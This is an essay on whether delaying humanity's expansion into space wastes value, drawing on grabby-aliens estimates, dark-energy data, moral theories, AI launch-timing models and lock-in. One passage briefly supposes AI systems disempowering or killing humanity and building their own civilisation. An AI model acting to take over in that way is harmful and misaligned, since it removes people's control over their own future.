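- **The number of hard steps.** Earth took about 0.4 billion years to produce life and has about 1.1 billion years left in which complex life can survive. Hard steps that succeed should, on average, divide the 5.4-billion-year window evenly, so the first figure suggests about twelve steps and the second about four. The model takes six as its middle value and anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.
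- **The birth rate.** Hanson and colleagues assume that our present date is a typical one for a grabby civilisation to begin. This sets the timescale, and they argue that it holds even if humans never expand.
- **The expansion speed.** At a typical starting date, grabby civilisations already hold a third to a half of the universe, in regions that would look far larger than the full moon. If they spread slowly, we should see some. If they spread at nearly light speed, they would arrive soon after their light did, and nobody would have long to look. Since we see none, Hanson and colleagues conclude that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

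In the main estimate, each civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants would meet another civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Assuming six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of outcomes puts the meeting about 0.5 to 2.2 billion years away, with a 1% chance that it happens within 19 million years. Assuming twelve hard steps and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, the middle half is about 0.2 to 0.9 billion years.

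If this is right, humanity's share is at most around a thousandth of the galaxies in the affectable universe, and delay shrinks it faster. When two civilisations are expanding towards each other and one starts a year late, the border between them moves towards the latecomer by half a year's travel. If they would otherwise have met after a billion years, the latecomer loses 3 × 0.5 ÷ 1 billion of its territory, or one part in 670 million. That is about eight times the rate at which galaxies slip out of range. For meeting times between 200 million and 2 billion years, the loss is between one part in 130 million and one part in 1.3 billion. These figures are somewhat too high, since the nearest neighbour limits expansion on only one side. Even so, a percentage point of safety would still be worth a delay of at least a million years.

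The model rests on thin evidence. Its birth rate comes from a single date, our own, and Hanson and colleagues themselves call the model "plausibly over-simplified". Its assumption that expansion is visible may also be wrong. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the empty sky rules out common galaxy-wide engineering but not machines that spread quietly. Ord describes how a civilisation could hide by delaying conspicuous activity in each galaxy until light from that activity could no longer escape the region the civilisation was going to settle.

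Hanson and colleagues accept that quiet expansion would remove the evidence about speed. It would weaken the estimates of meeting times less, because in the model these times don't depend on speed. Halving the speed halves the distances between civilisations and leaves each with an eighth as many galaxies, but they meet at the same time.

Waiting for astronomers to spot a rival before hurrying would be risky. If a civilisation set out towards us from a billion light years away at 90% of light speed, we could see it about 110 million years before it arrived. That would be plenty of time to react, but by then the civilisation would already have covered nine-tenths of the distance. A quiet one would give no warning at all.

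### Whether someone else would fill the gap

After a galaxy leaves our affectable universe, civilizations closer to it can still reach it, and in the grabby aliens model, civilizations eventually settle nearly every galaxy. If so, how much our delay wastes depends partly on what those other civilizations are like.

The philosopher William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, applies this idea to extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a technological civilisation in Earth's remaining hundreds of millions of years. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos. If each has an even chance, there is a 25% chance that neither happens. If the replacements would on average be as good as humanity, preventing extinction is worth about a quarter of what it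 would be if the alternative were an empty universe.

The physical losses from delay don't weaken this argument much unless there are rival civilizations. If another species took half a billion years to replace us, about 9% of the reachable galaxies would have moved out of reach by then. If other civilizations were also expanding, and the nearest was due to meet us in a billion years, the same delay would lose more than half the territory.

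A more serious doubt is whether a replacement species would evolve. MacAskill's estimate in effect assumes that getting from an ordinary mammal to a technological species isn't one of the hard steps. If it is, a second technological species would be very unlikely to evolve in Earth's remaining time, and only aliens could replace humanity.

On this argument, reducing extinction risk mainly affects who occupies our part of the universe. So anyone who thinks this is worthwhile must believe that the alternatives wouldn't be much better than human civilisation, and MacAskill suspects that most of his readers think they would be worse. He makes a similar point about AI systems that might disempower or kill humanity. They would probably build a growing civilisation of their own, so anyone who calls their takeover a long-term disaster must think that civilisation would be worse than ours.

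### If dark energy is weakening

The rate at which galaxies move out of reach depends on dark energy. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 if dark energy is constant. Ord considers how other values would affect travel. If w stays between −1 and −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies can ever be reached. If w stays above −1/3, there is no such limit and no yearly loss of galaxies. If w stays below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip", so a civilisation that had planned to wait would run out of time.

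Surveys usually fit a straight line, w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where a is the scale factor. Since a is 1 today, w₀ is the present value of w. *Supernovae Unite* (2026), which combines 2,884 exploding stars with other data, finds w₀ = −0.86 and wₐ = −0.60. That differs from a constant by 3.1 or 3.3 standard deviations, depending on the method, though a Bayesian comparison only weakly favours a changing w.

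Other recent results are similar. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) uses all six years of Dark Energy Survey data and finds a preference for changing dark energy of 2.2 standard deviations. Adding the early universe's afterglow and galaxy distances from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) raises this to 3.0. The combined figure is 2.6 without the supernovae, which are hard to calibrate. The DESI team reports a preference of 2.7 standard deviations in *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026).

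These analyses share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lahav and Shah equate 3.2 standard deviations with odds of about five to one in favour of dark energy that changes over time, and they judge the case "Not Proven", an old Scottish verdict.

Even a firm detection would not settle what happens in the future. With the supernova team's numbers, the straight-line fit crosses −1/3 when the universe is a little under twice its present size, then keeps climbing. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025), discussing an earlier fit of the same kind, calls this behaviour odd and looks for physical models without it. The limit on travel disappears because the fit extends a straight line into the future, which telescopes cannot observe.

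If w instead stopped at −0.8 and stayed there, the affectable universe would have a radius of about 24 billion light years and hold nearly three times as many galaxies, and the yearly loss would be about one part in 8 billion. Weakening dark energy would therefore somewhat reduce the loss from delay, or eliminate it. Only a Big Rip, which requires w below −1, would make waiting much more dangerous, and the fits put today's w above −1.

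Starlight would still be wasted at about the same rate. The estimates for aliens would barely change, because Hanson and colleagues already mostly calculate as if matter alone governed the universe's expansion.

Better measurements are on the way. The data needed for cosmology from Euclid, the European Space Agency's survey telescope, are scheduled for June 2027 (Aussel 2026, *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*), and the cosmology blogger telescoper expects no official cosmology results before then (2026, *Euclid DR1-Foundation*). Lahav and Shah think three years of supernovae from the new Rubin Observatory would probably be enough to pass the threshold for a discovery, if the best-fitting values don't change.

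## Moral views that raise, lower or reverse the cost of delay

On the total view, waiting a year loses about one part in 5.5 billion of the future's value. About 170,000 people die every day, so anyone who cares mainly about those now alive has a much stronger reason to hurry. People who think a small part of the universe would be nearly as good as all of it see almost no loss in waiting, and those who think settlers would spread more misery than happiness see waiting as good.

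### People who die during the wait

The usual case for the person-affecting view starts from the idea that if a woman had never lived, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. On this view, an empty galaxy harms no one, however many people might have lived there. Gottlieb (2023) takes the starting idea from the philosopher John Broome in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*.

The last part of Bostrom's 2003 paper addresses person-affecting views, which count only benefits and harms to particular people. He argues that people who hold these views in practice need to consider only those alive now, because almost any large decision changes which children are born and so makes hardly any particular future people better or worse off.

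If nobody alive today will live long enough to use the resources of space, extinction would cut about 40 years from the life of each of the 6 billion people alive when Bostrom wrote, or 240 billion years in total. He puts that loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but wouldn't override everything else.

The answer changes if some people now alive might survive to see settlement, for example because medicine learns to halt ageing. Forecasts of technology have such a poor record that Bostrom thinks it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1%. How much those people would gain is less clear. Bill Gates doesn't seem vastly happier than people of modest means, but future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom sees no clear reason why the value of such gains should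 level off. A 1% chance of a billion good years has an expected value of 10 million years, far more than the 40 otherwise at stake. Someone who reasons like this wants humanity to settle space within their own lifetime, and so has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on a version of this trade-off. The paper is about when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which he expects could cure ageing. It assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, launching now beats never launching when

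(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the launch safer. He gives everyone a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year and lets P, the risk of a fatal launch, fall by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting another year means a one-in-40 chance of missing a 1,400-year life, an expected loss of 35 years times the chance of success, less the one ordinary year lived in the meantime. The benefit is 1,400 years times the drop in P. The two balance when

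35(1 − P) − 1 = 1,400λP, which gives P = 34 / (35 + 1,400λ),

where λ is the rate at which the risk falls, about 0.105 for a 10% yearly reduction. It is then best to launch once P is down to about 19%. If the risk halves every year, the figure is 3.4%. The waits that Bostrom calculates follow this rule:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
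| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The model's constant death rate makes many of these waits too short. It implies that one in 40 people dies each year, or about 200 million, but the actual figure is 170,000 a day, which comes to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most of the deaths come late. With realistic death rates, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about ten years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 7%. Waits are still much shorter under the person-affecting view than under the total view, but the model exaggerates the urgency.

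Bostrom's more detailed versions account for the possibility that researchers learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. In one of them, human-level AI is five years away and the initial risk is 50%. The best policy is then to pause for 1.3 years after that AI exists and before anyone deploys it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also points out that the old, the ill and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and that a badly run pause could shift development to less careful groups or become a permanent ban.

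The same reasoning gives a different result for anyone concerned with humanity's whole future. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of launching with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. In such a model, each year of waiting adds the chance of extinction from other causes, which is far lower than the chance that any one person dies. If that chance is 0.01% a year and safety work cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, a launch with a 20% risk today should wait about 51 years, until the risk falls to 0.1%. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the launch should go ahead once the risk falls to about 1%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

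The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what people want for others. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom told readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and studied it because it may be one part of a more complex view. One reader complained that, by this analysis, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tenuous chance of immortality. In the simplest model, though, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of success is better than 40 in 1,400, or about 3%.

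Most people drawn to the person-affecting view probably don't hold it strictly. Gottlieb, following Beckstead, finds a moderate version more plausible, in which creating a happy person has some value but less than helping someone who already exists. Gottlieb's deliberately low estimate of the expected number of future people is 10¹⁵, which assumes a 1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years at 10 billion people per century. If creating a life counted for only a thousandth as much as saving one, creating those people would still be worth as much as saving a trillion lives, more than 100 times the number of people alive. Someone who accepts this arithmetic should agree with Bostrom's 2003 conclusion that safety matters more than speed. Only a strict view, or one that gives almost no weight to new lives, supports the 2026 paper's case for hurrying.

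### Counting later lives for less

Time discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a yearly rate r, a life t years from now counts for e^(−rt) of a life today. The table shows how many future lives equal one present life. The time in the last row is roughly how long light takes to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

| Years from now | Lives equal to one life today, at 1% a year | At 0.01% a year |
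|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 2.7 |
| 2.5 million | 10¹⁰⁸⁵⁷ | 10¹⁰⁹ |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, a thousand years is enough to remove almost all interest in settling space. At 0.01%, the next few thousand years still matter, but other galaxies are worth almost nothing, because the 10³⁸ brains that Bostrom imagined running in the whole supercluster are too few, by a factor of 10⁷¹, to offset a discount factor of 10¹⁰⁹. Discounting therefore means that a year's delay loses a larger share of the remaining value, but it also shrinks that value to what people could do near home and fairly soon. Someone who discounts at even 0.01% has almost no reason to care that three galaxies slip out of reach each year.

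Utilitarians commonly reject discounting in moral matters because they think pain is just as bad whenever it happens. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a Roman official could have justified killing hundreds of millions of people today to save one person in the year 26. It is reasonable to give distant benefits less weight because a catastrophe may prevent them, but this is a judgement about probability, and utilitarians can make it without caring less about the people affected. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that utilitarians may need some form of discounting after all if our actions could affect infinitely many people, because simple addition then no longer works.

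Discounting can favour delay as well as haste. In Bostrom's 2026 model, most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries away, so a discount rate makes people less willing to risk the life they have. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch now without discounting, but to wait 29 years at a 3% discount rate. If life after a launch would be twice as good as life now, it is again best to launch now, because impatient people don't want to wait for the improvement.

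### When more resources stop mattering

Bostrom's 2003 calculations assume that a thousand galaxies full of happy people are a thousand times as good as one. Many people would reject this. They might think that what matters is a flourishing civilisation with great art, deep friendships and a good understanding of the world, and that one galaxy, or even one planet, has room for nearly all of that.

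The table compares three ways in which value might grow. In the second, each doubling of the number of stars adds the same amount of value, starting from one star and assuming 10²¹ are within reach. In the third, n galaxies give n/(n + 1) of the greatest possible value, so the first galaxy provides half of it.

| How value grows | Share of value lost by a year's delay | Share lost if half the galaxies are never settled |
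|---|---|---|
| In proportion to resources | 1 part in 5.5 billion | 50% |
| Equally with each doubling | 1 part in 270 billion | 1.4% |
| Levelling off after about one galaxy | 1 part in 10²⁰ | 1 part in 20 billion |

On the third view, there is no hurry to reach distant galaxies. Safety matters even more than on Bostrom's view, because losing civilisation would still mean losing everything. Sharing is also easier, because two groups that hold this view could split the universe in half and each lose almost nothing. Two groups that value resources in proportion to their quantity would each see the split as a loss of half of everything.

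The average view, which ranks outcomes by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, has similar implications. Gottlieb argues that people who hold it should still care a great deal about the far future, since later generations may have better lives and so raise the average. But once the future population is large, making it larger barely changes the average. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far and 10¹⁵ people will live in future, with lives twice as good. Halving the future population would lower the average by only one part in 20,000, while extinction now would lower it by about half.

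Each side faces a serious objection. If value grows in proportion to the number of people, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are wonderful, which philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. The average view avoids this, but Gottlieb notes that it implies something that seems at least as bad, that adding a few miserable people can be better than adding many whose lives are good but below average. If value instead levels off as the population grows, one more happy life adds almost nothing when thousands of galaxies are already full of happy people, although it matters just as much to the person who lives it. There are proofs that every way of ranking populations violates some strong intuition, so counterexamples alone can't settle the dispute.

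For someone unsure which view is right, the proportional view may still decide how much delay matters, because it puts so much more at stake. Bostrom relies on something like this argument when he says that his conclusion holds as long as some significant part of value keeps growing with population. Whether the argument works depends on how one compares the two kinds of value. If a life counts the same on both views, 10³⁸ lives far outweigh any value that levels off. If each view's scale instead runs from zero to its own best possible future, and the proportional view gets a 1% weight, a year's delay loses only about one part in 550 billion of the best possible future's value. There is no agreed way to choose between these scales.

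### If settlement would do more harm than good

Suffering-focused ethics gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, to varying degrees. If suffering counts equally with happiness of the same intensity, settlement does more good than harm as long as suffering makes up less than half of all experience. If suffering counts ten times as much, its share has to stay below 9%, and if it counts a hundred times as much, below 1%. Gottlieb argues more generally that whether humanity should put more effort into having a future or into making that future good depends on the expected balance of happiness and suffering, and on how one weighs them.

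Gottlieb also thinks anything capable of conscious experience has well-being that counts, so a forecast has to cover more than human settlers. The writer Brian Tomasik worries that settlers would spread wild animals, most of which may live short and painful lives, and would run enormous numbers of computer programs that can suffer. Bostrom thought that any civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably also give its people lives worth living. That seems right, but factory farming shows that people who could afford to prevent a great deal of suffering may choose not to.

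War is another reason to expect a bad outcome. The philosopher Émile P. Torres argues that people who settled distant places would grow apart, first culturally and eventually biologically, until they had little reason to trust one another. No government could keep the peace between them, because a message takes over four years to reach even the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. Each settlement would know that others might have terrible weapons and could not prove that they were peaceful, so each would be tempted to strike first. Torres concludes that humanity should put off colonisation for as long as possible. The political scientist Daniel Deudney is more concerned with the Solar System, where the technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. He expects rival settlements to repeat the worst of Earth's politics with more destructive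 weapons, and thinks we should give up large-scale settlement for the foreseeable future.

Rendall replies that war over interstellar distances would be difficult and probably pointless. This works better against Torres than against Deudney. An attack on another star would take years or centuries to arrive, and the attacker would gain little that it couldn't find in an empty system nearby. But Mars and the asteroids are only months away, and people there would compete with the Earth for some of the same things. Distance is a weaker reply to the worry that a single hostile settlement could endanger all the others. It also wouldn't prevent cruelty inside a settlement, and might make it worse, since nobody could arrive in time to stop it.

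Another reply is that other civilisations may settle the galaxies even if we don't, in which case our staying home helps only if they would cause less suffering than we would. And, as Olson pointed out, a single launch by a group that disagreed would undo any agreement to stay home.

Delay by itself also does very little for those who expect settlement to be bad. Waiting a million years puts only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of range, so settling the rest in the same harmful way would cause almost as much suffering. Delay loses little value on the total view for the same reason. It helps a good deal if it becomes permanent, or if people use the time to make settlement kinder or to find out whether it would do harm. Those who expect a happy future can also support using the time in either of these ways.

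### If our universe is one of the small ones

In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014), Wei Dai asks whether people who value resources in proportion to their amount should care much about this universe. Dai starts from the "moral parliament", a proposal by Bostrom and Ord for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. These people imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how likely they think it is, and do what the delegates would agree on.

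Dai suggests that the delegates would have made a deal before learning what kind of universe they were in. Suppose it was equally likely to be small, with room for one unit of value, or large, with room for a million. Half the delegates think value grows in proportion to resources, and the other half think it levels off. If each group controls half the votes in each universe, the first group would give up all its votes in the small universe for an extra 1% of the votes in the large one, since it would lose a quarter of a unit in expectation and gain 5,000. The second group would accept because it cares about the two universes almost equally. Physics suggests that our universe can perform only a finite amount of computation, while others might have room for incomparably more. On this reasoning, we live in the small universe, and the delegates who care about astronomical waste have already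 traded away their influence over it.

The argument works only if people should honour a deal that nobody made. One could reply that we should honour only the bargains our moral theories would strike given what we now know about the universe, and then the proportional view keeps its votes. Dai found the conclusion puzzling too, and noticed that he still seemed to care about astronomical waste. The argument does show that multiplying value by size can backfire, since someone who cares most about the largest possible stakes may have to look for them somewhere other than astronomical waste.

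In a sequel, *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai considers how we might affect those larger places. Our universe might be a simulation running on a computer in a much richer one, and our descendants might find a way out or persuade the people running it to help them. Dai would leave any such attempt to a superintelligence descended from us, because the reasoning has many steps that no experiment can check, and one mistake could waste more value than our universe could hold. Critics may see this as "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger extracts money by promising an absurdly large reward that is very unlikely to be real. Dai doesn't rule this out, but says he is asking only that humanity get into a position to work out the answer. This gives us a reason to become better at philosophy before using up the resources such an attempt would need, but no reason to rush to other galaxies.

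### When to expand and whether to expand

Discounting and views on which value levels off mostly affect when to expand, and neither makes settlement bad. A high discount rate favours expanding soon or not at all, while value that levels off allows almost any delay that civilisation survives. Dai's argument mainly affects how much weight the whole question deserves.

On the person-affecting view, timing matters only if people now alive could benefit from distant settlement. If they could, each year matters a great deal, and a person with 40 years left loses their chance about 140 million times faster than galaxies move out of reach. Otherwise, someone who holds the view strictly has no reason to want distant settlement at any date, except to protect people already living.

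Suffering-focused views and the predictions of Torres and Deudney bear on whether a civilisation should expand into space at all. Changing the pace of expansion can't settle that disagreement, because one side regards successful expansion as a disaster. But people who are unsure which side is right can still agree to wait before expanding, since a civilisation that waits can still expand later but may be unable to recall self-replicating probes once it has sent them.

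## How the first claims on other stars could become permanent

Even if a civilisation can't recall self-replicating probes after launch, the first owners of a star may not keep it. Territory on Earth has changed hands many times. Settlers might lose a star in a war, sell it, or come to want something quite different from their founders. Anyone who thinks early claims will shape the whole future has to explain why they would last longer in space than on Earth.

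### Testing whether an effect would last

In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill argues that an event can matter for about as long as extinction would if it meets three conditions. It has to be path-dependent, meaning that history could easily have gone another way. Its effects have to persist for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and people have to be able to predict whether those effects make the future better or worse. He is responding to a common objection to trying to improve the far future, which is that the effects of anything short of extinction eventually fade.

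MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who say a feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The world can still change after a lock-in. If superintelligent AI let either the United States or China dominate the world, the winner's government might change greatly over the following centuries, but which country won could still determine much of what followed. Lock-in can also happen while people are still able to change course, as when a dictator could give up power but never will.

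Suppose governments adopt a "finders keepers" rule, under which the first group to reach a star system owns it. Before anyone launches, any one of many countries and companies might end up with most of the stars. Once one of them has sent fast probes to every galaxy within range, few other outcomes remain possible, so the rule seems to produce lock-in. The decisive moment would be the launch, which could come millions of years before anyone takes possession.

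The rule also meets the condition of path-dependence, since governments could have chosen another rule, or another country could have been a few years ahead. It meets the condition of persistence if the owners could hold on to their stars. Predictability is the hardest condition to meet. If nobody can tell whether one winner would use the galaxies better than another, we have no reason to favour any competitor, even though the race still locks in an owner.

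MacAskill replies that anyone who expects a civilisation run by AI to be worse than ours is already making such a comparison, and he sees no strong reason not to compare American and Chinese dominance too. He also argues that people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that nobody would be in a position to argue with them. That gives a reason to prefer some outcomes in extreme cases, but if two similar democracies were racing each other, the effect on the far future might be impossible to predict.

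### Why the first owner might keep a star

The first claims on other stars could become permanent if space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding a star system takes far fewer resources than capturing one, and if the owners or their chosen successors can last indefinitely. A star would then change hands only when its owner sold it or gave it away, and the starting distribution would strongly influence the final one.

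An analysis by the writer Beren Millidge supports the premise about defence. Rob Wiblin sets it out in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Wiblin imagines a war between two neighbouring galaxies that each use the energy of all their stars, and finds only three weapons worth considering.

- **Lasers** would arrive without warning. A beam of 10³⁵ watts would deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. But gunners in Andromeda would see our galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to get here. They could hit a star, because its path is predictable, but not a habitat that keeps changing course.
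- **Missiles** travelling at nearly light speed could steer towards a moving target. They would also be slower than their own light, so the defenders might see them coming and push them aside with lasers. A sideways push of one metre per second, a thousand years before impact, makes a missile miss by about 30 million kilometres unless it can correct its course.
- **Invasion ships** have to brake when they arrive, and in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes, Millidge points out that their exhaust would then point at the defenders for thousands of years. Magnetic sails would also give them away, because the drag that slows a ship makes it glow.

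An attacker would therefore probably lose more in a war than it would gain by taking the galaxy. Wiblin concludes that each galaxy would usually stay with whoever settled it first.

But MacAskill's claim is about star systems, which are much closer together than galaxies. The table shows how much of the defender's advantage depends on distance.

| Where the attack comes from | Distance in light years | Age of the gunners' information when a laser hits | Longest warning of a missile at 90% of light speed |
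|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4.2 | 8.4 years | 6 months |
| Opposite edge of the Milky Way | about 75,000 | 150,000 years | 8,000 years |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million | 5 million years | 280,000 years |

A missile from the nearest star at 99% of light speed would give only 16 days' warning. At shorter distances, attackers may even have the advantage. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that they already do where today's military satellites operate. Owning a galaxy therefore looks much more secure than owning one star among hostile neighbours.

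Defenders would also have to prepare. Wiblin recommends taking hydrogen out of the stars and spreading it among billions of moving habitats, which would use energy less efficiently than a swarm of collectors around each star. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sounds surprised at how often people tell him they are confident that defence will win. One reader of the talk put the chance at about 80%, but conceded that the most efficient structures might be too large to dodge attacks, so defending them would take a lot of resources. An attacker with far more resources might also overwhelm the defences by numbers. Under known physics, defence seems likely to have the advantage between galaxies, but nobody has tested any of these weapons or defences.

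To support the premise that owners can last, MacAskill first explains why they haven't so far. Rulers die, they can't fix the values of the next generation, and the institutions they leave behind stop serving their goals. Advanced AI could remove all of these limits. Rulers could live on as digital minds and design citizens who would never want to rebel. A dominant power could train an AI to enforce a constitution and store copies in many places. If a working copy's goals seemed to have changed, officials could reload the original and ask it what the constitution means, much as Americans could ask James Madison about the US constitution if he were still alive.

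A group wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes rulers who secure their position for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. If the periods kept doubling, 27 of them would last more than a billion years. With a 95% chance of success each time, the rulers would have a 25% chance of getting that far. This assumes the risk stays at 5% even for periods of hundreds of millions of years, and there is no evidence about that. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his own argument that this may be the most important century in history.

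### Race, auction or plan

If the first distribution tends to last, the method of distribution matters a great deal. MacAskill mentions finders keepers, an auction and a planned allocation. Suppose three countries want the galaxies. Country A has 5% of the world's people and 25% of its wealth, and can launch a year before anyone else. Country B has 15% of the people and 60% of the wealth. Country C has 80% of the people and 15% of the wealth.

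| Rule | A's share of the galaxies | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, with equally fast probes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| First come, first served, with B's probes 1% faster | almost none | almost all | 0% |
| Auction in which each country bids all its wealth | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Equal share for every person | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Each rule for dividing up the stars turns a temporary advantage into a lasting one. An auction lets whoever is rich on the day of the sale keep their economic power for as long as they hold the stars. Equal shares per person, which sound fairest, depend on who counts as a person, and a country able to create a million digital citizens overnight would have an obvious reason to do so. MacAskill warns that a misguided plan could last as long as a bad outcome from a race to claim stars. Its designers might not even consider which groups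 will hold power in the long run.

Country B can launch after country A and still win the race if its probes are faster, because the distances are so great. If A launches a year earlier at 80% of light speed and B's probes are 1% faster, B overtakes A about 80 light years from Earth. A would need a head start of about 900 years to reach every star in the Milky Way first, and 31,000 years to reach Andromeda first. So a country racing to other galaxies should often keep improving its probes rather than launch the ones it has.

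An early lead is harder to overtake near the speed of light, because later probes can't go much faster. Someone who launches towards Andromeda at 80% of light speed could lose to a rival who leaves 600,000 years later. At 99%, the rival could win only by leaving within about 25,000 years, and at 99.9%, within about 2,500. The result of a race would therefore be hardest to undo once spacecraft are almost as fast as physics allows. If AI speeds up research as much as Forethought expects, the gap between the first usable probe and a nearly perfect one might be only years or decades.

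### What a race selects for

A race for the stars may also change those who win it. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce a claim to an empty star system against ships travelling at a large fraction of light speed, so he assumes that whoever lands first gets it. In his model, ships land at a star, grow a colony there and send out more ships. Colonies have different values and choose their own strategies. After enough generations, the colonies at the frontier all descend from the ones that moved fastest, whatever the original settlers wanted.

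The average number of new colonies that each frontier colony founds is

G = R(s) / (C × A)

where R(s) is the resources it has built up after s years, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds that have to leave for one to survive the journey. If the next star is x light years away, the colony's descendants advance at a speed of x divided by the time between landings, which includes both the s years of growth and the flight. Frontier colonies behave in whatever way makes this speed greatest while keeping G at 1 or above. If G were higher, they could use the surplus to move faster. So G settles at exactly 1, and on average only one of all the seeds that leave a star founds another colony.

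Suppose the next star is 100 light years away and ships travel at half the speed of light. A colony that grows for 200 years before launching ships advances at a quarter of light speed, while one that first spends 1,000 years building cities advances at a twelfth. The city builders' descendants will find nearly every new star already taken. Staying longer for any other reason, such as to enjoy the place, has the same effect.

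If the danger per light year is constant, selection favours frontier colonies that wait to send out seeds until their growth begins to slow, because a rapidly growing colony can soon send many more. Hanson suggests that settlers who followed this strategy from the beginning would not leave the Solar System until growth had slowed here. They would also put a lot of resources into making seeds tough, because halving the danger per light year reduces the number of seeds needed to its square root. A million seeds that are twice as tough would do as well as a trillion ordinary ones.

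Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Frontier colonies use up whatever supports rapid growth and move on, while those that fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. In this case, the first claims would not be permanent, because the owners would soon abandon them, but the damage would last. A slower wave of settlers might use what was left. Hanson leaves this possibility mostly unexplored, though he notes that a wave moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would cover less than half the volume.

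Wei Dai asked in an email exchange, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions, so that the interiors might survive. Hanson doubted they would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model. *Space races* raises a more basic doubt about Hanson's selection argument, which needs many short hops. Probes that fly directly to distant galaxies go through few generations, so the frontier has less time to change, and the values that arrive could be close to the ones that left. The selection argument therefore seems weak between galaxies. It seems much stronger within them, because settlers would still have to spread through each galaxy, and crossing the Milky Way in hops of 100 light years takes about 1,000 hops.

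Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, emphasises that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, a condition that the 1998 paper had assumed away. In nature, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a tribe, but larger groups mostly compete. This lack of large-scale cooperation lets biologists predict behaviour from selection. If settlers could bind themselves to common rules before they scattered, Hanson's prediction would be much weaker.

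### Rivals who won't agree to slow down

Agreements work only for some rivals. Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that he thinks people often confuse. One is a wasteful race, in which everyone burns resources to get ahead although all of them would prefer a slower pace. Coordination could solve this, since everyone would gain from an agreement. Someone who wanted to turn the galaxies into paperclips would sign as readily as anyone else, because burning resources leaves less material for paperclips.

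The harder problem is what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake. His example is a group that burns an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Such a group has no reason to sign an agreement, because it wants the burning itself. The strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, is that people with good values can usually copy a rival's strategy and differ only in how they use the resources they gain. It fails with locusts, because people who copy them destroy the resources they hoped to use.

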